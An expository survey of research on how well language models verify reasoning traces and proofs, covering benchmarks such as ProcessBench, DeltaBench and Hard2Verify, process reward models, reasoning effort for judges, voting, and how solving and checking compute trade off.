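A reasoning model's final answer is often a single number that a program can compare with a key. Its raw trace is harder to check because it is long and many of its mistakes don't affect the answer. Unlike a finished proof, a trace includes guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections, and researchers disagree about whether a mistake still counts once the model has fixed it. In an early test on raw traces, in February 2025, reasoning models found fewer errors than older chat models, the opposite of the ProcessBench result. Newer reasoning models score higher than those chat models did, but partly because they flag more passages overall, including sound ones.

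### A right answer does not certify the steps

For each part of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and experts looked for errors in all of them. Many of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning:

| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of those, with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
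| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The share of correct-answer solutions with flawed steps was higher on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was notably worse than the rest. On Omni-MATH, grading by final answer alone would pass all 241 sound solutions but also 259 flawed ones, so just over half of the solutions that passed would contain an error. A wrong answer is much better evidence that the steps are flawed than a correct answer is that they are sound. Fewer than 1% of solutions combined a wrong answer with steps that the experts considered sound, and Zheng and colleagues removed those from the test.

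Early reasoning models, like the chat models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions, sometimes reached correct final answers through flawed solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. When o1 reached the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. An olympiad solution has to justify every step, so some of the failed solutions may have left steps unjustified rather than stated anything false.

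Stronger models seem to reach right answers through flawed reasoning less often. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions that a baseline model had sometimes answered correctly, but only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers that way, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 11 of 26, and o4-mini 12 of 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions because the set contains only problems that are easy to get right for the wrong reasons.

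Generating more answers doesn't eliminate flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that such solutions persisted across models and sampling methods. They particularly inflated pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach that answer through flawed reasoning.

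### What counts as an error when the trace corrects itself

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how unclear the word "error" can be. A panel of open models looked for defects in traces by Nemotron 3 Super, a reasoning model, on the 2026 AIME. One problem is to find the smallest set S of integers with exactly 4,040 "cousins". A cousin is a set of the same size that shares no element with S and can be paired off with it so that the two numbers in each pair differ by 1.

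Step 21 of the trace includes the false claim that S can't have cousins if it contains consecutive numbers, but {0, 1} has the cousin {−1, 2}. Step 22 gives the correct rule, which forbids only three consecutive numbers. The argument in step 49 is for a true statement but doesn't cover every case. The trace breaks off mid-sentence after about 200 steps, without an answer. The panel rated the false claim as minor, the gap in the argument as major and the missing answer as fatal.

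*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the strictest definition. It labels prefixes, meaning everything from the start of the solution up to a given step, and calls a prefix wrong if it contains any logical error. The mistake in step 21 therefore makes every prefix from that step onwards wrong, even though the next step corrects it. Labelling prefixes this way amounts to finding the first error, as ProcessBench requires.

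*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labels for traces that recover from a mistake. "Error propagation" means that later steps build on a flawed premise, and "error cessation" means that the model reflects and stops relying on it. Under these labels, the steps after the correction can count as sound.

Automatic labels of the Math-Shepherd kind can err in the other direction by marking a wrong step as correct, and this happens more often as models get better at correcting their own mistakes. In one common version, a step counts as correct if any of a model's eight continuations from it reaches the right answer. If the model has a 30% chance of noticing and fixing a mistake in each continuation, at least one of the eight will succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), and the wrong step will pass.

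*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having another model read each successful continuation. A continuation that succeeded by explicitly revising the step in question counts as a failure for that step. This correction raised the labels' F1 against human labels by between 3 and 16 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. A PRM trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels.

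Which errors count depends on what the check is for. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that most errors in a trace are weak evidence about whether its answer is right. The study used Gemini models to split 1,260 traces into steps and record which earlier steps each step relied on. In traces from the three reasoning models studied, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. The 79.6% figure may be too high, because any links the Gemini models missed would make some errors look unconnected to the answer.

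Valid reasoning can include false statements. A proof by contradiction starts by assuming something false, and a search through possibilities assumes each in turn. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues counted 161 patterns of the first kind and 2,514 of the second. A verifier that marks each sentence as true or false will flag these steps even when the reasoning is sound.

The defects that the panel in *Reasoning Jury* found in traces did not reliably predict a wrong answer. The panel found at least a minor defect in 372 of the 384 traces that ended in a wrong answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 that ended in a right answer, so most of the traces it flagged had the right answer. Those flags may help someone choose clean examples for training, but rejecting every flagged trace would throw away about a third of the right answers. People did not check the panel's findings, so some of the defects may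 not be real.

### DeltaBench: finding every faulty section

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests verifiers on raw traces. Its 1,236 traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and average 4,418 tokens. They cover mathematics (562), programming (373), the natural sciences (154) and general reasoning (147).

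Marking every paragraph would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs into sections, each covering one subtask. A trace has 16 sections on average. Annotators with graduate degrees marked each section for errors and usefulness. The verifier reads the whole trace and has to list every faulty section.

The scores use precision and recall. Recall is the share of faulty sections that the verifier flags, which corresponds to the true negative rate (TNR). Precision is the share of flagged sections that are faulty. F1 here is the ordinary kind, not balanced F1, and is calculated for each trace and then averaged. These are some of the results, in percent:

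| Verifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, chat model | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chat model | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o, chat model | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat model | 32.3 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 27.0 |
| o1-preview, reasoning model | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 | 22.2 |
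| Qwen2.5-32B, chat model | 30.1 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| o1-mini, reasoning model | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's traces | 17.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 13.0 |

He and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no advantage as critics, but o1-mini had beaten GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench. The last row shows a sharper reversal. Training on R1's traces had raised the score of a Qwen model of this size by about 30 points on ProcessBench, but here it is associated with a 10-point drop.

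### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The mix of subjects doesn't explain the conflict, because the reasoning models also trail GPT-4o on the mathematics problems alone.

Trace length explains why all the models did badly, but not why the chat models scored higher. DeltaBench traces are nearly six times as long as the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench, which average about 760 tokens by Wang, Singh and colleagues' count. In He and colleagues' DeltaBench tests, critic models did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000, but the decline affected both R1 and GPT-4o. PRMs were steadier across lengths because they score sections in sequence, though they performed worse overall.

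Splitting a trace into separate claims also helps a chat model, which supports the idea that long inputs are difficult in themselves. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did better on DeltaBench when it judged claims one at a time than when it judged the whole trace at once. But Qwen3-4B often approved whatever claim came next, so splitting a trace is not enough if the model can't judge the individual claims.

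DeltaBench also differs from ProcessBench in asking for all the errors rather than only the first. To test whether this mattered, He et al. also scored some models on the first error alone. GPT-4-turbo found it in 57% of traces, GPT-4o in 37%, Qwen2.5-32B in 31% and R1 in 30%. R1 was still behind, so asking for every error did not cause its poor result. The comparison leaves out o1-mini and o1-preview.

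The choice of traces matters more. He and colleagues first checked the final answers automatically, then sent annotators the traces that appeared to have gone wrong. The test therefore leaves out most of the generated traces that reached the right answer, which were about 65% of the total. As a result, a verifier that flags errors too readily loses little on this test, whereas on ProcessBench it would lose points for rejecting sound solutions.

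The scoring adds to this advantage. According to Wang, Singh and colleagues, who reproduced it, the official method also counts a section as faulty if the annotators called it useless, even when it has no error. It ignores flags after the last section the annotators marked. Suppose a trace has 16 sections and the annotators marked only sections 4 and 8. A verifier that flags all 16 gets credit for both, and only its six false alarms among the first eight sections count against it. It scores 25% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 40%, about the same as GPT-4-turbo's average, while a cautious verifier that flags only section 5 scores zero.

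The results in the table fit this explanation. The older GPT-4-turbo and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both beat GPT-4o, mostly through higher recall. R1's flags were correct about as often as GPT-4o's, but R1 flagged fewer of the faulty sections.

An experiment with PRMs gives more direct evidence. A PRM scores each section, and the researcher chooses a cutoff below which a score counts as an error. Under He and colleagues' main rule for choosing the cutoff, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a recall of 30% and an F1 of 29.2. Under a second rule, the same model's recall rose to 74% and its F1 to 46.5, which is higher than GPT-4-turbo's. He and colleagues set this result aside because the second rule forces a PRM to call a fixed share of sections wrong. But the result suggests that a critic could raise its score a lot just by objecting more often.

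How readily o1-mini reports errors can't fully explain its score on DeltaBench. On ProcessBench's olympiad problems, it located far more of the errors than GPT-4o did, so it had no general bias against reporting them. Something about the long traces or DeltaBench's prompt must have lowered its score.

He and colleagues' analysis of failed responses offers a partial answer. Models trained on R1's traces often solved the problem themselves instead of criticising the solution. That would explain how the Qwen model could do so well on one benchmark and so badly on the other. R1 and o1-preview also failed to follow the instructions fairly often, and o1-preview tended to assume that a trace was correct without examining it properly. (The analysis contradicts itself about GPT-4o. One sentence rates it worse than R1 and o1-preview at following instructions, and another reports that it never failed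 to follow them.)

DeltaBench therefore shows that early reasoning models, given these instructions, flagged too few of the faulty sections in long traces, but it is weak evidence that they were worse than chat models at telling a faulty section from a sound one. Running the same models on both benchmarks with one prompt and one scoring rule would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Do newer reasoning models reverse the result?

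Newer reasoning models beat the old chat models' DeltaBench scores, but by less than their progress on other tests would suggest. Wang, Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort on 1,226 of the traces. They left out ten because Opus returned empty responses on them even after several retries. The table gives their results in percent. The false alarm rates follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy:

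| Verifier | Faulty sections flagged | Other sections flagged | Balanced accuracy | F1, official scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, one run | 42.6 | 21.6 | 60.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, all flags from three runs | 61.5 | 38.1 | 61.7 | 48.2 |

GPT-5.4 scores about 6 points higher than GPT-4-turbo's 40.8, and even a single run of gpt-oss-120B scores well above R1 and o1-preview. But the newer models used a different prompt. Wang, Singh and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to that prompt, and they did not run GPT-4-turbo with it.

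The official F1 also exaggerates the differences between the newer models. It rises from 39.7 to 47.2 across the first three rows, while balanced accuracy stays within two points of 60%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 flags more of the faulty sections than gpt-oss-120B does, but it also flags nearly twice as many of the others. Combining the flags from three runs of gpt-oss-120B has almost exactly the same effect. (The false alarm rates count flags after the last section that the annotators marked, so they will be too high if the annotators stopped before the end of some traces.)

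The same models judge tidy solutions much better than raw traces. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4's balanced F1 was 83.9 on the competition solutions in Hard2Verify and 61.8 on the traces in DeltaBench. Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and 58.4. Some of the gap is probably not due to the messiness of raw traces, because DeltaBench also covers a wider range of subjects and counts useless sections as faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, which are newer and lead on JudgeBench, may have narrowed the gap.

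Traces have also grown longer. Nemotron's traces on the 2026 AIME averaged about 13,000 tokens, three times the DeltaBench average. The most common defect the panel reported in them, at 27% of the total, was a long stretch of reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected.

The panel's explanations had some practical value. Wang, Singh and colleagues had Nemotron redo the 877 problem attempts that the panel had flagged. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. Both versions named the same steps, so the extra 5 percentage points came from the explanations and severity ratings.

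### PRMs for raw traces

Most process reward models (PRMs) were trained on tidy solutions, so they may misjudge a trace that backtracks. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ReasonFlux-PRM* by using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score traces and written solutions from R1 and a Gemini reasoning model on 1,000 problems. Its scores for the two models' traces overlapped heavily, while its scores for their written solutions were more clearly separated. This is only indirect evidence that the PRM misjudges traces, because the two sets of traces may have been similar in quality.

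In a more practical test, Zou and colleagues used each of several PRMs to select 1,000 traces from a pool of 59,000, then trained Qwen2.5-14B on each selection. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's selection did worse on all four tests than one trained on a random selection. The model trained on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's selection did much better. Using that PRM to score the written solutions instead of the traces made little difference. The trained model's 2024 AIME score rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30. Its 2025 AIME score did not change, and its scores on the other two tests rose by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

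Zou and colleagues then trained a PRM for traces. Its training signal for each step combines GPT-4o's assessment of the logic, how well the step follows from the previous one, and how closely it resembles the corresponding step of the written solution. The resemblance score discourages irrelevant wandering, but if the written solution is wrong, it favors the steps that led to the mistake over a step where the correct approach was raised and dropped. GPT-4o's assessment can offset this only if GPT-4o detects the error. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM selected better training examples than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which makes it a useful filter but doesn't establish that it can locate the faulty steps in a trace.

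## Does more thinking time help a judge as much as a solver?

Longer thinking makes reasoning models better judges, at least when the judgment requires reasoning. It is unclear whether it helps judging as much as solving, because none of the studies below measured both on the same problems at the same effort settings. In the closest comparison, which uses two open OpenAI models, the result differs for each set of problems. The evidence is clearer on how to use a judge's thinking time. In one direct test, a single long judgment beat a majority vote over as many as 16 quick ones.

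### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would run one model on one set of problems as both solver and judge, at the same effort settings, and compare the share of errors that extra thinking removes in each role. If a score rises from L to H out of 100, that share is (H − L) / (100 − L).

The effect of thinking time on solving and judging is better compared by the share of errors it removes, because gains in percentage points would be misleading. Suppose longer thinking raises the share of problems a model can solve from 40% to 70%, which removes half of its failures. Now suppose the same model judges pairs of answers by solving each problem and picking the answer that matches, and guesses when it can't solve the problem. Its judging score rises from 70% to 85%, which is a gain of 15 points instead of 30 but also removes half of the errors. Guessing doesn't change this share because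 it halves the errors both before and after. If a judge relies entirely on solving, longer thinking should therefore remove the same share of errors from its judging as from its solving. A clear difference would be evidence that judging draws on some other ability.

Wrong labels can make the formula understate a judge's improvement. If they cap a judge's score at 90, a rise from 70 to 80 removes half of the errors the judge could avoid, but the formula gives only a third. Shares for judges on expert-labelled tests are therefore probably too low.

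Effort settings also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a keyword in the system prompt sets the effort of these two open models to low, medium or high. A higher setting makes the chain of thought longer on average but does not fix its length. At "high", a model could use 20,000 tokens to solve a problem and far fewer to judge a solution, so a fair test should also report how many tokens the model used in each role.

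### Judging at low, medium and high effort

Tan and colleagues ran o3-mini on JudgeBench's pairs of answers at all three settings. The table gives its scores in percent, along with the number of pairs it got wrong:

| Kind of question | Pairs | Low | Medium | High | Errors, low to high | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 57 to 50 | 12% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 30 to 10 | 67% |
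| Mathematics | 56 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 9 to 7 | 22% |
| Coding | 42 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 100 | 7 to 0 | 100% |
| All | 350 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 80.9 | 103 to 67 | 35% |

Extra thinking removed 35% of the errors made at low effort. More than half of those errors were on knowledge questions, where it removed only about one in eight. On the other three kinds of question together, it removed 63%. The low figure for mathematics means little, since it rests on a net change of two pairs. Tan and colleagues did not have o3-mini solve the same questions, so these figures can't be compared with the share of solving errors that extra thinking would remove.

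Judges of olympiad solutions also improved with more thinking. On Hard2Verify, where the judge marks every step of a solution, Pandit and colleagues found that balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by a relative 12.3%, which implies an increase from about 76 to 86. GPT-5 gained the fewest points but closed the largest share of its gap to a perfect score, about 40%, versus 34% for gpt-oss-120B and 28% for gpt-oss-20B.

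Balanced F1 makes it hard to see what changed. At high effort, the longest thinking setting, gpt-oss-120B accepted about 94% of the correct steps and caught about 62% of the wrong ones. At low effort, it would have caught only about 46% of the wrong steps if it had accepted correct ones at the same rate.

### The same models as solvers

OpenAI published solving scores for the two gpt-oss models at the same settings, so a rough comparison is possible. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam covers very difficult questions from many fields. The models had no tools on AIME, GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam.

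| Task | gpt-oss-120B, low to high | Shortfall removed | gpt-oss-20B, low to high | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging steps, Hard2Verify | 61.5 to 74.6 | 34% | 59.7 to 70.9 | 28% |
| Solving, AIME 2025 | 50.4 to 92.5 | 85% | 37.1 to 91.7 | 87% |
| Solving, GPQA Diamond | 67.1 to 80.1 | 40% | 56.8 to 71.5 | 34% |
| Solving, SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 to 62.4 | 28% | 37.4 to 60.7 | 37% |
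| Solving, Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 to 14.9 | 10% | 4.2 to 10.9 | 7% |

Whether thinking helped these models more with solving than with judging proofs depends almost entirely on the solving test. Compared with judging, it helped far more on AIME, about as much on science questions and software repairs, and much less on Humanity's Last Exam.

AIME is also competition mathematics, but its problems ask only for a number, and both gpt-oss models could solve more than 90% of them at high effort. Most Hard2Verify problems call for a proof, and even the frontier models that wrote the test's solutions usually failed to produce a fully correct one. The gpt-oss models might gain much less from extra thinking on those problems than on AIME. Finding out would require experts to mark their proofs at each setting. Marking and reviewing Hard2Verify's 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, so marking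 one model's proofs for all 80 problems at low and high effort to the same standard would take about 400 hours.

### When extra thinking is wasted

Some judges do no better with more thinking time. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, each with a reference solution. Raising the model's effort from default to high increased its reasoning from about 2,400 to about 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost from $7 to $29. At both settings, it agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 84% of the proofs. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out.

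On a different sample of 200 proofs, gpt-oss-120B's agreement with human graders rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting, which removed 43% of its disagreements. Failing every proof in that sample would have given about 69% agreement, so at minimal effort the model did little better than that. Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model. It probably also depends on the starting point, because Gemini's default setting already included a fair amount of thinking.

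Disputed marks could also have hidden an improvement in Gemini's grading. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-mark 40 proofs on which a panel of three cheaper judges had disagreed with the human grader. GPT-5.5 saw neither verdict, and it agreed with the panel on 18. Many of these disputes were about standards, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. But disputed marks can't explain the whole result. When all three judges had to pass a proof, the same panel averaged 90% agreement on Gemini's 200 proofs, so Gemini had room to improve.

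A detailed prompt can provide some of the same benefit as thinking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines LLM judges that evaluate AI-written clinical notes and tend to miss omissions. One prompt, chosen by an automatic search, scored 0.546 on 151 pairs with reasoning off and 0.669 at high effort. The best handwritten prompt scored 0.635 with reasoning off and gained only 0.013 at high effort, which is within sampling error. The two prompts therefore had similar scores at high effort. The handwritten prompt may already have listed checks that the judge had to work out for itself when using the other prompt.

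Extra thinking can also make a judge worse. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how each of three small Qwen3 models judged with thinking on and off. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, where it also gave the largest gain per extra token. Judgments about safety and knowledge improved little, and some got worse. In the individual cases the researchers read, thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

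Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small network to decide, for each pair of answers, whether the judge should think. The training maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a set limit. A network trained on one mix of questions could exceed that limit or choose badly on another. To guard against this, the training gives extra weight to the examples the judge gets wrong when calculating accuracy, and to the examples that use the most tokens when calculating token use. When the mix of questions changed, the network was more accurate for the number of tokens used than the alternatives they tested.

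### One long judgment or several short ones

A developer can ask a judge the same question several times and take a vote instead of letting it think longer. Pandit and colleagues compared the two approaches using gpt-oss-20B. They collected 32 low-effort judgments of each Hard2Verify solution, drew between 4 and 16 at random, and took the majority verdict on each step, repeating the draw ten times for each number of votes. Voting hardly improved on a single low-effort judgment, and even 16 votes performed far worse than one high-effort judgment.

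Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking steps is naturally sequential, so thinking longer about each step helps more than several rushed readings. Another reason is that voting makes a judge more consistent in whatever it already tends to do, whereas longer thinking can change that tendency. A majority vote of five independent readings lowers a 30% chance of catching an error to 16%, as with whole proofs, but raises a 70% chance to 84%. If half of the wrong steps start at 30% and half at 70%, the overall rate stays at 50%.

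Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found the pattern that this arithmetic predicts. They built a test from difficult cases left over from their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked other models which of two solutions was right. Guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | One judgment (%) | Majority of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, reasoning model | 84.5 | 92.0 |
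| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, reasoning model | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, chat model | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat model | 56.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, chat model | 43.2 | 35.4 |

Voting removed nearly half of the errors for both reasoning models, which were usually right without it. GPT-4o was wrong more often than right, and voting made it less accurate. Voting also helped the more accurate judge when the judges saw one wrong solution at a time. o1-preview rejected 69% of these with one judgment and 79% with five, while Flash Thinking rejected only 56.5% with one and gained nothing from voting. Reasoning training can therefore make voting more useful by moving a judge from usually wrong to usually right.

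Voting worked better on ProcessBench, where the judge names the first wrong step. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, a vote over eight readings raised QwQ-32B's balanced F1 from 74.5 to 76.8, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces from 54.5 to 60.9. The answer format probably helped. If 40% of the readings name the correct step and the rest scatter over several others, that step still wins, but a yes-or-no vote on it would fail.

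Examining each step in a separate run scored higher still, at 79.3 and 64.8, with about as many runs as the eight-way vote. More detailed marking helps only if the judge can handle the individual steps. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of only the position of the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52 to 63, but the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker judge, fell from 45 to 34.

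The rule for combining verdicts also affects how often a judge agrees with human graders. When Grayzel ran gpt-oss-120B three times on the same proofs, a majority vote agreed with the human graders on 84.7%, slightly less than the 85.1% average for single runs. Passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement to 88.8%. Huang, Tang and colleagues tested the same idea, which they call a pessimistic rule, on IMO-GradingBench. It suits a judge that is too lenient.

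Requiring every judge on a panel to agree can backfire when one of them is strict. On ProofBench, another set of competition proofs with expert marks, one member of Grayzel's three-model panel passed only 61% of the proofs that experts had passed. The panel passed 58.5% of those proofs when all three models had to agree, compared with 82% under a majority vote. It also agreed with the experts slightly less often overall, at 89.4% compared with 91.3%.

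### Dividing compute between solving and checking

When a problem has a short final answer, a developer can do without a judge by generating many solutions and taking the most common answer. Checking has to beat this vote for the same compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measures the compute for S solutions with V checks each as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. If the two are equally long, 64 unchecked solutions take as much compute as 8 solutions with 7 checks each.

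When one model both solved problems and checked the solutions, a simple vote among its answers was more accurate than checking at small compute budgets. Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had trained as a verifier, needed 8 times as much compute to match the vote on MATH problems by checking, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. On the 2025 AIME, the reasoning model QwQ-32B needed 4 times as much compute to match the vote and 16 times as much for a 2.5% gain. The chat model Llama-3.3-70B also needed about 4 times as much to match the vote on MATH, so these results don't show that reasoning training made checking a better use of compute.

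With enough compute, checking solutions beats voting, because voting stops improving once the most common answer is clear. If that answer is wrong, generating more solutions won't correct it. On the 2024 AIME, which was hard for Llama-3.1-8B, checking scored almost twice as high as voting but used 256 times the compute. Better verifiers should make checking worthwhile at smaller compute budgets. Training Llama-3.1-8B to verify, rather than only prompting it, cut the compute it needed for a given result by a factor of up to 16.

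Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to split a growing budget C between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. At a hundred times the budget, the best split has about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each.

Zhao and colleagues tested the high-compute end of this range. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model, wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each one up to 50 times, rewriting it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. They selected the solution with the highest average verdict, and when the leading candidates were close, the model compared them directly. On 15 AIME problems, the model got 1 right with a single attempt, 4 by taking the most common of 200 answers, and 8 with checking. On 140 logic puzzles, the corresponding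 scores were 63, 75 and 97. Taking the most common of 1,000 answers instead of 200 did not improve the score on either test.

In one AIME problem, only 1 of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, while 124 reached the same wrong one. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, and the most common wrong answer passed 36%. The highest-scoring wrong answer passed 76%, so it would also have passed a majority vote over the checks. Ranking by the average score preserved the difference between 98% and 76%, which is why repeated checks could help here even though majority voting helped so little on Hard2Verify.

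The full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks reduced this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12. With Flash, the system still got 7 of the 15 AIME problems right.

Using a quick judgment to decide whether to try again takes much less compute. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), a model answers with thinking on, judges its answer with thinking off, and tries again if it rejects the answer. Adding this judge helped in a range of settings. With a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 60% when it started over after a rejection and 63% when given its earlier answer and the criticism. Adding a separate reflection stage lowered the score to 47%.

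The case for spending compute on a reasoning judge is stronger when the alternative is another kind of scorer. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares reasoning models with reward models that score an answer without writing any analysis. Across seven benchmarks and three generators, a reasoning model choosing among 8 candidates did as well as or better than a reward model choosing among 64, with similar or less total compute. This doesn't contradict Singhi and colleagues' result, because the comparison is with a reward model rather than a vote over final answers, and many of the judges were larger than the models that wrote the solutions.

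The difference was greatest for code. As the number of candidate programs grew, the reward models' choices got worse, because each extra candidate was another chance for a faulty program to receive a high score. The reasoning models' choices kept improving. A simple vote over answers doesn't work for programs or proofs, so extra candidates are of little use without a good judge or a program that can test them.

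## Are the mistakes of stronger models harder to catch?

Stronger models' mistakes are generally harder to catch. In the clearest demonstration, one verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Neither the verifier nor the two generators reasoned at length. Tests on reasoning models mostly show the same pattern, but the strongest generator's mistakes are not always the hardest to catch.

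Training improves the generator as well as the verifier, which affects how to measure progress. If an old verifier catches half of an old generator's mistakes, a new verifier might catch 80% of them but only half of the subtler mistakes that a new generator makes. A developer who uses the newest model in both roles would then see the same catch rate.

Before reasoning models existed, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, even among summaries in which people had found a fault. But as the models got larger, their ability to criticise their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty of doing so. The paper warned that this trend might not be fundamental, and that reinforcement learning on both writing and criticising might end it. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that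 large versions of Google's PaLM 2 were generally good at judging small versions' answers, probably because small models make more obvious mistakes.

### Fifteen models check each other

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using 14 open models and GPT-4o. Each model served as both generator and verifier on 12 benchmarks containing 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. To compare generators fairly, they measured the true negative rate (TNR) only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, using one wrong answer per generator for each problem.

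The figures of 68% and 17% come from the mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. The weak generator was Llama-3.1-8B, and the strong one was Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same decline in all three subject areas. It also appeared with a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts.

Verifiers were slightly more likely to accept right answers from stronger generators, but their approval became much less informative because they also accepted a much larger share of wrong answers. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right answers from both Llama and Qwen3-32B, its approval would roughly triple the odds that a Llama answer was right but raise the odds for a Qwen3-32B answer by only about 14%.

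Wrong answer keys could account for some of the decline. When a key is wrong, a strong generator will often give the correct answer, and a verifier that accepts it loses credit. But to explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%, more than half of the selected problems would have to have wrong keys, which is implausible.

### What makes the mistakes harder to see

Weak models often make mistakes that are easy to catch. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and the lack of any final answer. A verifier can often notice such errors without being able to solve the problem, but they became less common as generators got stronger.

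One problem in the study is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both numbers are 2 (probability 1/36) or both are odd (25/36), for a total of 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but also counted the case where the sum is odd, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and found the right answer.

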